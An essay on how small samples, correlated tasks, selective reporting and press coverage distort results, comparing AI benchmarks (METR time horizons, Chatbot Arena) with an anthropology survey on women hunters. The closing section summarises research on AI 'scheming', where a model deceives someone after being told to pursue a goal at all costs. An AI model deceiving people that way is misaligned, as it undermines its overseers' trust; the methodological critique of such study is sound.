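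Changes in tooling also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a model tested after that could beat one tested earlier partly because of the upgrade. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, because the rest don't work reliably on its system. It reports both facts on its results page, so readers can allow for them.

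The amount of computing each model uses can determine which one looks better. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that answer without a long chain of working. They gave both the same total number of tokens, so the version with shorter answers got more tries. The two did about equally well on pass@k on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models stayed ahead on newer and possibly harder competition problems. A comparison with one try each would have favoured the reasoning models by letting them use more tokens.

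Testers have to choose the tools, the instructions, the number of tries and the token limit, but they can report those choices and run the model at several token limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

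## Few tasks, related tasks and few people

Even when developers choose tasks fairly and score them correctly, a benchmark with few tasks gives an imprecise score. Suppose a model completes 9 of 30 tasks, or 30 percent. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage, gives a 95 percent interval of 17 to 48 percent. For a share p of n tasks, the limits are

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

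where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 90 successes in 300 tasks, the interval narrows to between 25 and 35 percent.

Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty but doesn't change any bias from an unrepresentative choice of tasks. People often confuse the two problems. For example, a critic might call a benchmark too small when the problem is that its tasks are too tidy, and the developers might then add hundreds more tidy tasks.

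In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied methods from statistics and experimental design to language model evaluations. Miller advised researchers to publish a standard error with each score and to compare two models question by question rather than by their totals.

Suppose Model A completes 300 of 500 tasks and Model B completes 280. If a researcher treats these as separate samples, A's lead of four percentage points has a margin of error of about six points, so the lead could easily be luck. But suppose 260 of the tasks were completed by both models, 40 by A alone and 20 by B alone. Comparing the models task by task then cuts the margin to three points, so the lead is probably real.

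The usual standard error relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent cases scatter in a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warned against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, because it usually makes the error bars much too small. For example, if a model completes 30 tasks out of 30, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail, while Wilson's interval is 89 to 100 percent. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

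### What related tasks are worth

These intervals assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Tasks from one source tend to succeed or fail together, since a model that knows a piece of software well will do better on every task that involves it. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

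SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects. If the projects supplied equal numbers, each would supply about 42. If results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 5.1, and the 500 tasks would be as informative as about 99 independent ones. For a model that scores 50 percent, the margin of error would grow from 4.4 points to 9.9.

Adding tasks from the same 12 projects would hardly help. However many the developers added, the benchmark could never be worth more than 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120, independent tasks. If they took the same 500 tasks from 100 projects instead, with five from each, the set would be worth 357. (The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, and the true value will differ between benchmarks and models.)

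Related tasks, like the hunting survey's double-counted societies, mainly make a sample look larger than it is. Repeated attempts can do the same. Eight attempts at each of 230 tasks make 1,840 runs but cover only 230 tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress that depends on a small set of tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to express AI ability in units that people understand. The paper puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

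The method needs a human completion time for every task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, because 4 is the square root of 2 × 8. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

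These times are rough. In a study of its own method, METR (2026) found that about 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80 percent of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task that one person finished in eight hours could have a true length of three hours or 24.

Contractors are also new to the project, so someone who works on it every day would usually be faster. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

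METR then runs the model on each task, typically six to eight times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The task length is t, the 50 percent horizon h is the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success, and β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete a one-minute task 98 percent of the time, a one-hour task 82 percent of the time and a 48-hour task 30 percent of the time. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 71 minutes.

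So a model with a 12-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 50 percent is also an average across tasks of about that length, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

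The suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. To compute the confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. This accounts well for related tasks, because draws that miss a whole family show how much the result depends on it.

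### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, testers need many tasks of about that length and longer. METR has repeatedly run short of such tasks as models have improved.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, notes that the leading models' time horizons ranged from one to four hours in 2025, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. If a model completed 7 of 14 independent tasks, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 27 to 73 percent. METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks, so its estimates are less uncertain than this, but only if the curve has the right shape.

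METR (2026) responded to the shortage with a new version of the suite that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was soon too few. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early March 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because researchers more often have to guess how long people would take on long tasks.

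The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, the interval spans about 15 months of progress, so the measurement couldn't reliably distinguish Opus 4.6 from models released much earlier or later. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

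### Which way the analysis pushes the horizon

A wide interval allows for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for faults in the human times or in the shape of the curve. METR tested several such choices in a March 2026 study, mostly on Opus 4.6, the model nearest the end of the suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
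| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Lower for most recent models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Allow for noise in the human times | About 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |

All four changes lower the 50 percent horizon of the best models. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that month, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

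Much of this comes from very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should take a person a minute or two. Such failures are almost impossible under the standard curve, so it has to become flatter to fit the data. A flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, and there are few long tasks to pull it down. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance was now strictly better.

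Noise in the human times also raises the top estimates. The longest tasks in a list are probably shorter than recorded, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length or the person timed was unusually slow. METR estimated this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and projecting the trend back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7.5 hours instead of 12, though METR stresses that the projection is very uncertain.

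The result for private tasks has a different cause. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on RE-Bench, a small set of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model may just be good at that kind of work. Either way, five tasks out of about 230 account for most of a five-hour difference in the estimate.

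METR averages only the successful human attempts, although the people who failed would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes the failed attempts into account and gets horizons 28 to 47 percent higher. If this correction and METR's noise adjustment could simply be multiplied, they would nearly offset each other, leaving Opus 4.6's horizon 6 to 18 percent below the published figure. METR's choices therefore don't all lean the same way, though most of those that METR itself examined do.

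### How fast the horizon grows

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another independent reanalysis, assumes steady exponential growth and finds a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

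The two results are consistent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long but would still take the same time to double.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For instance, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones, so the hard tasks would look shorter and METR would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR for it.

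Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the scale. They let the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI curve, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The chart probably exaggerates how much models improved while their horizons were between two and 30 minutes.

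The 80 percent horizon is in more dispute than the 50 percent one. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's figures for it are too high by about a factor of ten because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A few very hard one-hour tasks are enough to keep a model below 80 percent, and easy ones can't make up for them. METR's own alternative curves mostly raised the 80 percent horizon, at most doubling it. Because these two reasonable analyses disagree about the direction of the correction, the published number is a poor basis for deciding which jobs to hand over to a model.

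### Beyond software

METR's interval accounts for chance in which tasks were picked, but only among tasks like those in the suite. These are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score, so the interval is of little use for judging how well AI does other work.

METR tried to fill the gap in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using existing benchmarks from other fields. Horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but differed a lot in length. In a preliminary version of the study with fewer fields, horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and video understanding were roughly similar to those for software. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter. The choice of field makes far more difference than any change to the curve or the human times. METR expects horizons across all economically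 valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

The comparison between fields is also less exact than the software results. METR did not collect new human times for each benchmark, and *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that the study relied on rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about the tasks. *BRIDGE* proposes predicting human times from how well models do, which would be much cheaper than hiring people; METR has spent several researcher-years on an incomplete set of human times. But human times derived from models' results are no longer an independent standard for judging those models.

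METR updated its own suite on 20 November 2026. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

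The new suite includes longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results show that a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers doesn't carry over to all the work of an AI researcher, but there are too few tasks to establish how far behind models are on judgement in general.

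Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked for the same gap in figures OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the projection, since Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from other benchmark scores. METR had already cautioned that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. It therefore didn't hide the problem, but readers who see only the chart won't see the warning.

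### Developers with and without AI

A model can have a long horizon and still not save people much time. To measure the effect on work directly, METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with experienced developers who maintain open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fortune reported that the 16 developers expected AI to speed them up. Their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but they still believed it had made them faster.

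The 95 percent interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown was probably real for these people, but its size was uncertain. The trial covered 246 tasks, about 15 per developer. Each developer worked both with and without AI, which largely cancelled out differences in general speed but not differences in how much AI helps each person. For those, the sample is 16 people, however many tasks they do. All 16 knew their projects well, which leaves less for an AI tool to add. METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

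METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

Selection was a bigger problem for the larger sample than its margins of error. By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some refused to join a study that would make them do so for half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

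Suppose AI saves 80 percent of the time on one task in five and 10 percent on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long by hand. The true average saving is 24 percent. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps most, the study will find about 18 percent. If they hold back all of them, it will find 10 percent.

The missing developers also lower the estimate of AI's benefit, since those who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured time without AI is too short, which also understates AI's benefit. METR probably made these problems worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second.

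METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound on the speed-up. That is reasonable, but some of the faults could have made the estimate too high. Developers said that when they had AI, they chose tasks that suited it, so the measured saving may not apply to the rest of their work. Some said that the quality of their code differed with and without AI. Those who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to report their hours. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

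METR avoided the problem in a later pilot by giving everyone the same task, so nobody could hold one back, and by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two models instead of AI with no AI, and it covers only one task, so it can't show whether the speed-up would be similar on another.

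### Who the humans are

Claims that AI has reached or passed human level depend on a human baseline, which is how people score on the same tasks. Testing few people makes the baseline imprecise, just as using few tasks makes a score imprecise. Suppose five people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on their average is about 19 points either way, and a longer test won't reduce it much if the spread comes from real differences in ability. A ten-point lead over that average therefore doesn't show that a model does better than similar people do on average.

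The choice of people can also bias the comparison. Generalist doctors working alone set a lower bar than specialist teams, and contractors new to a project set a lower one than its maintainers. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found that researchers often neither designed nor documented them well enough to support claims about AI and people. They recommend that researchers decide which population the baseline represents, recruit enough people from it, test people and models under comparable conditions, and report the uncertainty in both results. Their checklist also covers who took part and how.

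METR describes its contractors, but its main chart shows little about how often they fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this makes models look worse than they are, because a fixed 50 percent standard doesn't account for people failing long tasks too. The essay also fits a success curve to the human attempts and finds the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

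Comparing models with people's actual success rates is fairer in principle, but whether a contractor fails a long task depends partly on how long they are willing to keep trying. The human curve may therefore reflect patience and pay as well as skill. When the human and AI curves have similar slopes, a small change in either one also greatly shifts the point where they cross, so a few people who gave up early could add hours to a model's horizon.

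## How one result becomes the accepted picture

The 1968 book and the 2023 paper both became famous, but specialists and the general public took different things from them.

### What readers took from the 1968 book

Popular writing about *Man the Hunter* tends to follow the title and the chapters on hunting. One example is *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather*, a November 2023 article in Scientific American by the anthropologists Cara Ocobock and Sarah Lacy. They described the volume as an argument that hunting drove human evolution, and illustrated it with William Laughlin's claim that life as a hunter supplied "all the other ingredients for achieving civilization". They also accused contributors of ignoring their own evidence, writing that Hitoshi Watanabe had recorded Ainu women hunting with dogs but still treated men as the main providers of meat.

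In their 2026 history of the phrase "Man the Hunter", Venkataraman and colleagues argue that critics have misread the book of that name. One easily checked example is a 2023 academic paper in which Lacy and Ocobock wrote that the volume presented hunting partly as a chance for men to show off to potential mates. According to the history, that idea isn't in the volume, and anthropologists took it up only in the 1980s and 1990s. The dispute over Watanabe is harder to settle, because both sides agree that Watanabe described Ainu women hunting but disagree about how much it mattered to the chapter's argument.

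Venkataraman's team also concede that Washburn's choice of title caused much of the confusion, and that many of the criticisms apply to Washburn and Lancaster's chapter, which doesn't mention that women usually do the gathering and food processing in living foraging societies. They therefore ask critics to name the chapter they object to. This is reasonable because the chapters contradict each other.

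Specialists instead took up Lee's case for gathering. In the NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Robert Kelly recalled that anthropologists of the mid-1960s were coming to think that foragers ate mostly plants gathered by women. Some wanted to call these peoples "gatherer-hunters". Lee later remarked that the book could just as well have been titled *Woman the Gatherer*.

The feminist anthropologist Sally Slocum, in her essay "Woman the Gatherer", reprinted in 1975, condemned the hunting account as "a theory that leaves out half the human species". She argued that human cooperation more likely began with mothers sharing gathered food with their children than with men's hunting, and that containers for carrying food and babies may have been among the first tools. Frances Dahlberg, another feminist anthropologist, used the same title for a collection of essays in 1981. Its chapter on Agta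 women hunters brought the best-known case of women hunting to many readers, under a title that described women as gatherers.

A later chapter on the history of this work, also called *Woman the Gatherer*, describes it as a "rhetorically powerful alternative" to Man the Hunter. Many of the women who developed it were at the start of long careers. Irven DeVore, who had edited the 1968 volume with Lee, came to accept part of their case. In 1987 he and John Tooby called the new model a "healthy corrective", although they still preferred a version of the hunting hypothesis.

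The myth of Man the Hunter had fallen into disfavour among anthropologists by the late 1970s, according to the University of Calgary's *Women were successful big game hunters, challenging beliefs about ancient gender roles*. OpenStax's *Sex, Gender, and Sexuality in Anthropology*, a section of an introductory textbook, lists the ability to "critique the 'man the hunter' thesis" as a learning outcome. This evidence doesn't fit well with Ocobock and Lacy's statement that the theory has dominated the study of human evolution for nearly half a century, but it fits better with their other examples, which are museum dioramas, cartoons and films.

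So the 1968 volume didn't settle the specialists' view of hunting, though Lee's survey of 58 societies came closer to settling their view of gathering. Ember's 1978 recount contradicted the survey, and Kelly's textbook accepts the recount, but writers still repeat Lee's conclusion. The NPR story gave it to listeners without mentioning Ember's. The 2026 history, which Kelly co-wrote, also states that Lee "demonstrated" that gathering supplied more calories on average, and cites no objection there.

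Lee's figures on working hours spread even further. *The Politics of Egalitarianism* describes how Marshall Sahlins used Lee's material for his idea of the "original affluent society", which he first presented at the 1966 conference and refined in a book in 1972. Lee's first count had left out the chores people did in camp, so the error favoured Sahlins's argument that foragers had plenty of leisure. Later researchers have challenged both the theory and the evidence, but Venkataraman and colleagues still call the idea a prominent cultural product of the conference.

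### How 50 of 63 became "as much as men"

The 2023 paper reached the public through a press release from its publisher, the Public Library of Science, titled *Shattering the myth of men as hunters and women as gatherers* (2023). Much of the coverage repeated the release's wording. Popular Science's *Women have been skillful, purposeful hunters in most foraging societies* quoted only Cara Wall-Scheffler, the paper's senior author. The radio programme Marketplace told listeners in *Debunking the myth of the male hunter* (2023) that the study had "debunked" the old story.

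As the result spread, the number stayed the same but its meaning changed.

| Where it appeared | What women do |
|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, June 2023 | Hunt in 50 of the 63 societies with explicit data on hunting |
| Press release, same day | Hunt in "at least 79%" of the societies analysed |
| Popular Science | Hunt in at least 79 percent of past and present foraging societies |
| Sapiens, April 2025 | Hunt "just as much as their male counterparts" |

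The press office's "at least" turned an estimate into a minimum. *Popular Science* then applied the figure to all foraging societies in its opening paragraph, though it mentioned further down that the 79 percent referred to the societies studied. The claim in the last row comes from the introduction to a Sapiens podcast, *Hunting, Gathering, and the Fluidity of Gender Roles* (2025), which attributes it to the study. The newspaper *El País* used a similar headline in 2023. But Anderson and colleagues counted societies and did not measure how much women hunted compared with men.

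An earlier finding about ancient graves changed in the same way. The archaeologist Randy Haas found the 9,000-year-old burial of a woman with hunting tools in Peru, then reviewed 27 burials of people with such tools across the Americas, 11 of whom were women. His team used this review to estimate that women made up 30 to 50 percent of the people buried with hunting tools. Smithsonian magazine's *Early Women Were Hunters, Not Just Gatherers, Study Suggests* reported this as "up to 50 percent of prehistoric big game hunters". Haas's discovery had prompted Wall-Scheffler to begin the survey, and journalists often presented the two results as supporting each other.

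Some reporters did better. Smithsonian magazine told readers that the team had started with 391 societies and found data on hunting for only 63. NPR quoted Kelly, who called the tally "genuinely new and useful." Kelly said that little in its picture of women's hunting was new to specialists except the claim about large game, and wanted to check the sources for that claim. NPR also quoted Venkataraman's warning against sweeping conclusions from 63 groups, but still ran a headline saying that the study "upends" the old assumption.

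### Who believed it, and who heard the correction

By October 2024, the attention tracker Altmetric had recorded mentions of the paper by Anderson and colleagues by 376 news outlets, 26 blogs and 1,362 accounts on X. That put it ninth among 234,306 items from the same journal. Altmetric also listed 34 citations in research publications, about one for every 11 news outlets.

Even the citations don't show that specialists accepted the result. Venkataraman and colleagues, writing before their critique appeared, listed eight scientific articles that had already cited the result. One was about colour in the study of old handwriting, and another tested how fast women and men can launch darts with a spear-thrower. Researchers who need a reference for a passing remark about women hunters have little reason to check how a survey coded individual societies such as the Maidu.

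The specialists who did check the survey rejected its main conclusion. The critique's 15 signatories wrote that every known contemporary foraging society has a gendered division of labour, and that the survey did not overturn this consensus. Fifteen people can't establish what the whole field thinks, and other anthropologists disagreed with them. Haas defended the sample as well structured and high quality, and argued that more data is not always better. Ocobock and Lacy repeated the 79 percent figure in Scientific American.

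The evidence suggests that the paper changed public accounts far more than specialist opinion. Specialists already knew most of what it got right. Kelly told NPR that many more women had entered anthropology by the 1980s, and that they often had better access to women in foraging societies and had written many new accounts of women's activities, including hunting. Most newspaper readers had heard only the old stereotype, so the paper's claims were new to them.

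The critique reached fewer people. One of its co-authors, commenting on the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Still more about the frequency of women hunting* (2024), wrote that the press had "overwhelmingly ignored" it, apart from *The Times* of London. But The College Fix also covered the preprint, in *Scholars question study finding ‘prevalence’ of female hunters in ‘forager societies’*, and Dolan (2024) interviewed Venkataraman for *Scientists say media storm around “Myth of Man the Hunter” study*. Venkataraman called the earlier reporting "completely unjustified and misleading", but had been milder in 2023, telling the magazine *Science* that the survey "pulls a lot of these things together".

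The co-author blamed the ideological appeal of the original result and complained that journalists had not interviewed independent experts. That complaint is too sweeping, since NPR had interviewed both Kelly and Venkataraman. Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that news media and journals both prefer novelty, which would favor a paper that overturns a stereotype over one that partly restores it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare this case with critiques of equally surprising studies that appealed to the other political side.

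Corrections in science often have little effect. *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (Banobi, Branch and Hilborn, 2011) tracked citations of seven prominent papers and their rebuttals. Researchers cited the originals 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the rebuttals did not change how often the originals were cited each year.

The journal published a *Correction* in August 2024, 14 months after the paper. It kept the 79 percent figure, so it could hardly have changed the public account. Scientific American's online article, which predates both the critique and the correction, still gave that figure without a note in June 2026.

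### The best of several versions

AI results also spread as single numbers, and companies sometimes choose which numbers the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings, and developers quote a high rating when they launch a model.

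Singh's team examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before launching its Llama 4 models. The team also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received different ratings, so a company could benefit from entering the same model twice.

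How much it can gain depends on the number of votes. On a scale of this kind, a model that wins 10 times as often as it loses against an opponent is rated 400 points above that opponent. Near an even contest, one rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points in win rate. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5 ÷ √3,000, or 0.91 percentage points, which is about 6.3 rating points.

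If a company tests n equally good variants and publishes the best, the score is too high on average by

inflation = c(n) × e

where e is the standard error and c(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws c is 1.54, so the published rating is about ten points too high. If the variants really differ in quality, with a standard deviation of v, the company will usually pick a better one. The expected gain then splits into two parts:

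real gain = c(n) × v² ÷ √(v² + e²)

luck = c(n) × e² ÷ √(v² + e²)

The table takes e as 6.3 points and compares equal variants with variants whose quality varies by 20.

| Variants tested | Luck, equal variants | Luck, varied variants | Real gain, varied variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 4 | 38 |

Luck therefore matters most when the variants are nearly the same, and this is also true on ordinary benchmarks. If ten models each have a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly on a 500-question test, the best of the ten will score about 53.4 percent on average.

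LMArena disputed much of the study, replying that its policy on testing before release was public, that any developer could submit models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody could use. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, arguing that Singh's team had treated real differences between models as luck. LMArena compared this to complaining that the best shooter in professional basketball is only an average player who got lucky.

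The table supports LMArena on that point. When variants differ, most of the winner's lead is real, and votes cast after the release will gradually reduce the part due to luck. But Chatbot Arena measures how well a model pleases its voters, and trying 27 variants is a good way to find one that does this especially well. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second. Meta did not release that version to the public, and the one people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. More votes would not have corrected that difference, because the two ratings belonged to different models.

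The second advantage Singh's team found was greater access to data. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data (19.2 and 20.4 percent), while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7 percent. To measure the effect of such data, the team trained a model on different amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena pointed out that an automated judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. The increase is still good evidence that models can be tailored to this kind of question, though it is weak evidence of how many points any company gained on the leaderboard.

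The study has a conflict of interest, since several of its authors worked at Cohere, a company that enters models in the Arena. But most of its recommendations would help any reader, such as publishing the scores of all tested variants and limiting how many a company may test. A reader who knew the number of variants could use the formula above to estimate how much of the winning score was due to luck. Nobody can do this for the hunting survey, because its team never reported how many societies dropped out at each stage.

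### Where METR's chart went

METR's time-horizon chart has become a standard exhibit in arguments about the future of AI. Its users have treated its caveats very differently.

Forecasters kept many of these warnings. Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) used METR's trend in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. They used two methods to estimate when a model would match the best human programmers. One extended the trend, allowing for it to speed up. The other started from a benchmark of research tasks and added time for the ways in which real engineering is harder, such as large codebases and slow feedback. The forecast therefore included a numerical allowance for the warning that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, although the size of that allowance was largely a matter of judgement.

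The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, is also careful. It says that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. That figure apparently comes from METR's horizon for an 80 percent success rate, which is much shorter than the horizon on the main chart. The sentence limits the claim to programming and to "some tasks", and an official who read only that sentence would still have a fair idea of the result.

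Headlines left out more detail. Faisal's article on METR's November 2026 update was titled *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which leaves out both software and how often the models fail. Newsroom America's headline about the same update kept the words "on Verifiable Tasks". Faisal's title overgeneralizes in the same way as the reports on women's hunting, which presented a share of 63 societies as a share of all foraging societies.

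Which caveats matter depends on what a reader wants from the chart. Suppose a forecaster thinks horizons double every four months and wants to know when they will reach a certain length. If the true horizon is 35 percent below the published one, as some of METR's alternative curves imply, the date moves back by

4 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.65) = 2.5 months

Naam found a 33-fold gap in OpenAI's figures on its own staff. If the horizon for everyday work is that much shorter than the chart implies, the forecast date moves later by 4 × log₂(33), or about 20 months. Specialists argue about the shape of the curve, but a forecaster who gets it wrong makes a much smaller error than one who forgets that the tasks are tidy software problems with checkable answers.

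METR's May 2026 notice about measurements above 16 hours came sooner and was plainer than the correction to the hunting survey. It appeared on the page itself, where new visitors would see it, but it could not be added to copies of the chart already in slides and articles.

### Apes that seemed to talk

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, risks repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach language to apes. That earlier field also had trouble with striking results.

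Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language, was the most famous of those apes. She once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this as a new name for the animal. But she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. One episode isn't enough to tell which reading is right, no matter how often people retell it.

Herbert Terrace set out to collect better evidence with another chimpanzee, Nim. His team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, some of which seemed to follow rules of word order. When they studied videotapes of the sessions, they saw that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs moments before. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely imitating them. Recording so many combinations had not helped, because the teachers' prompting affected many of them in the same way.

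Summerfield's team say that ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to credit animals with human traits, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They think work on scheming could repeat these faults. They recommend stating hypotheses in advance, using proper control conditions and taking care with words that imply intentions. For example, if a model deceives someone after being told to pursue a goal at all costs, researchers should test it without that instruction.

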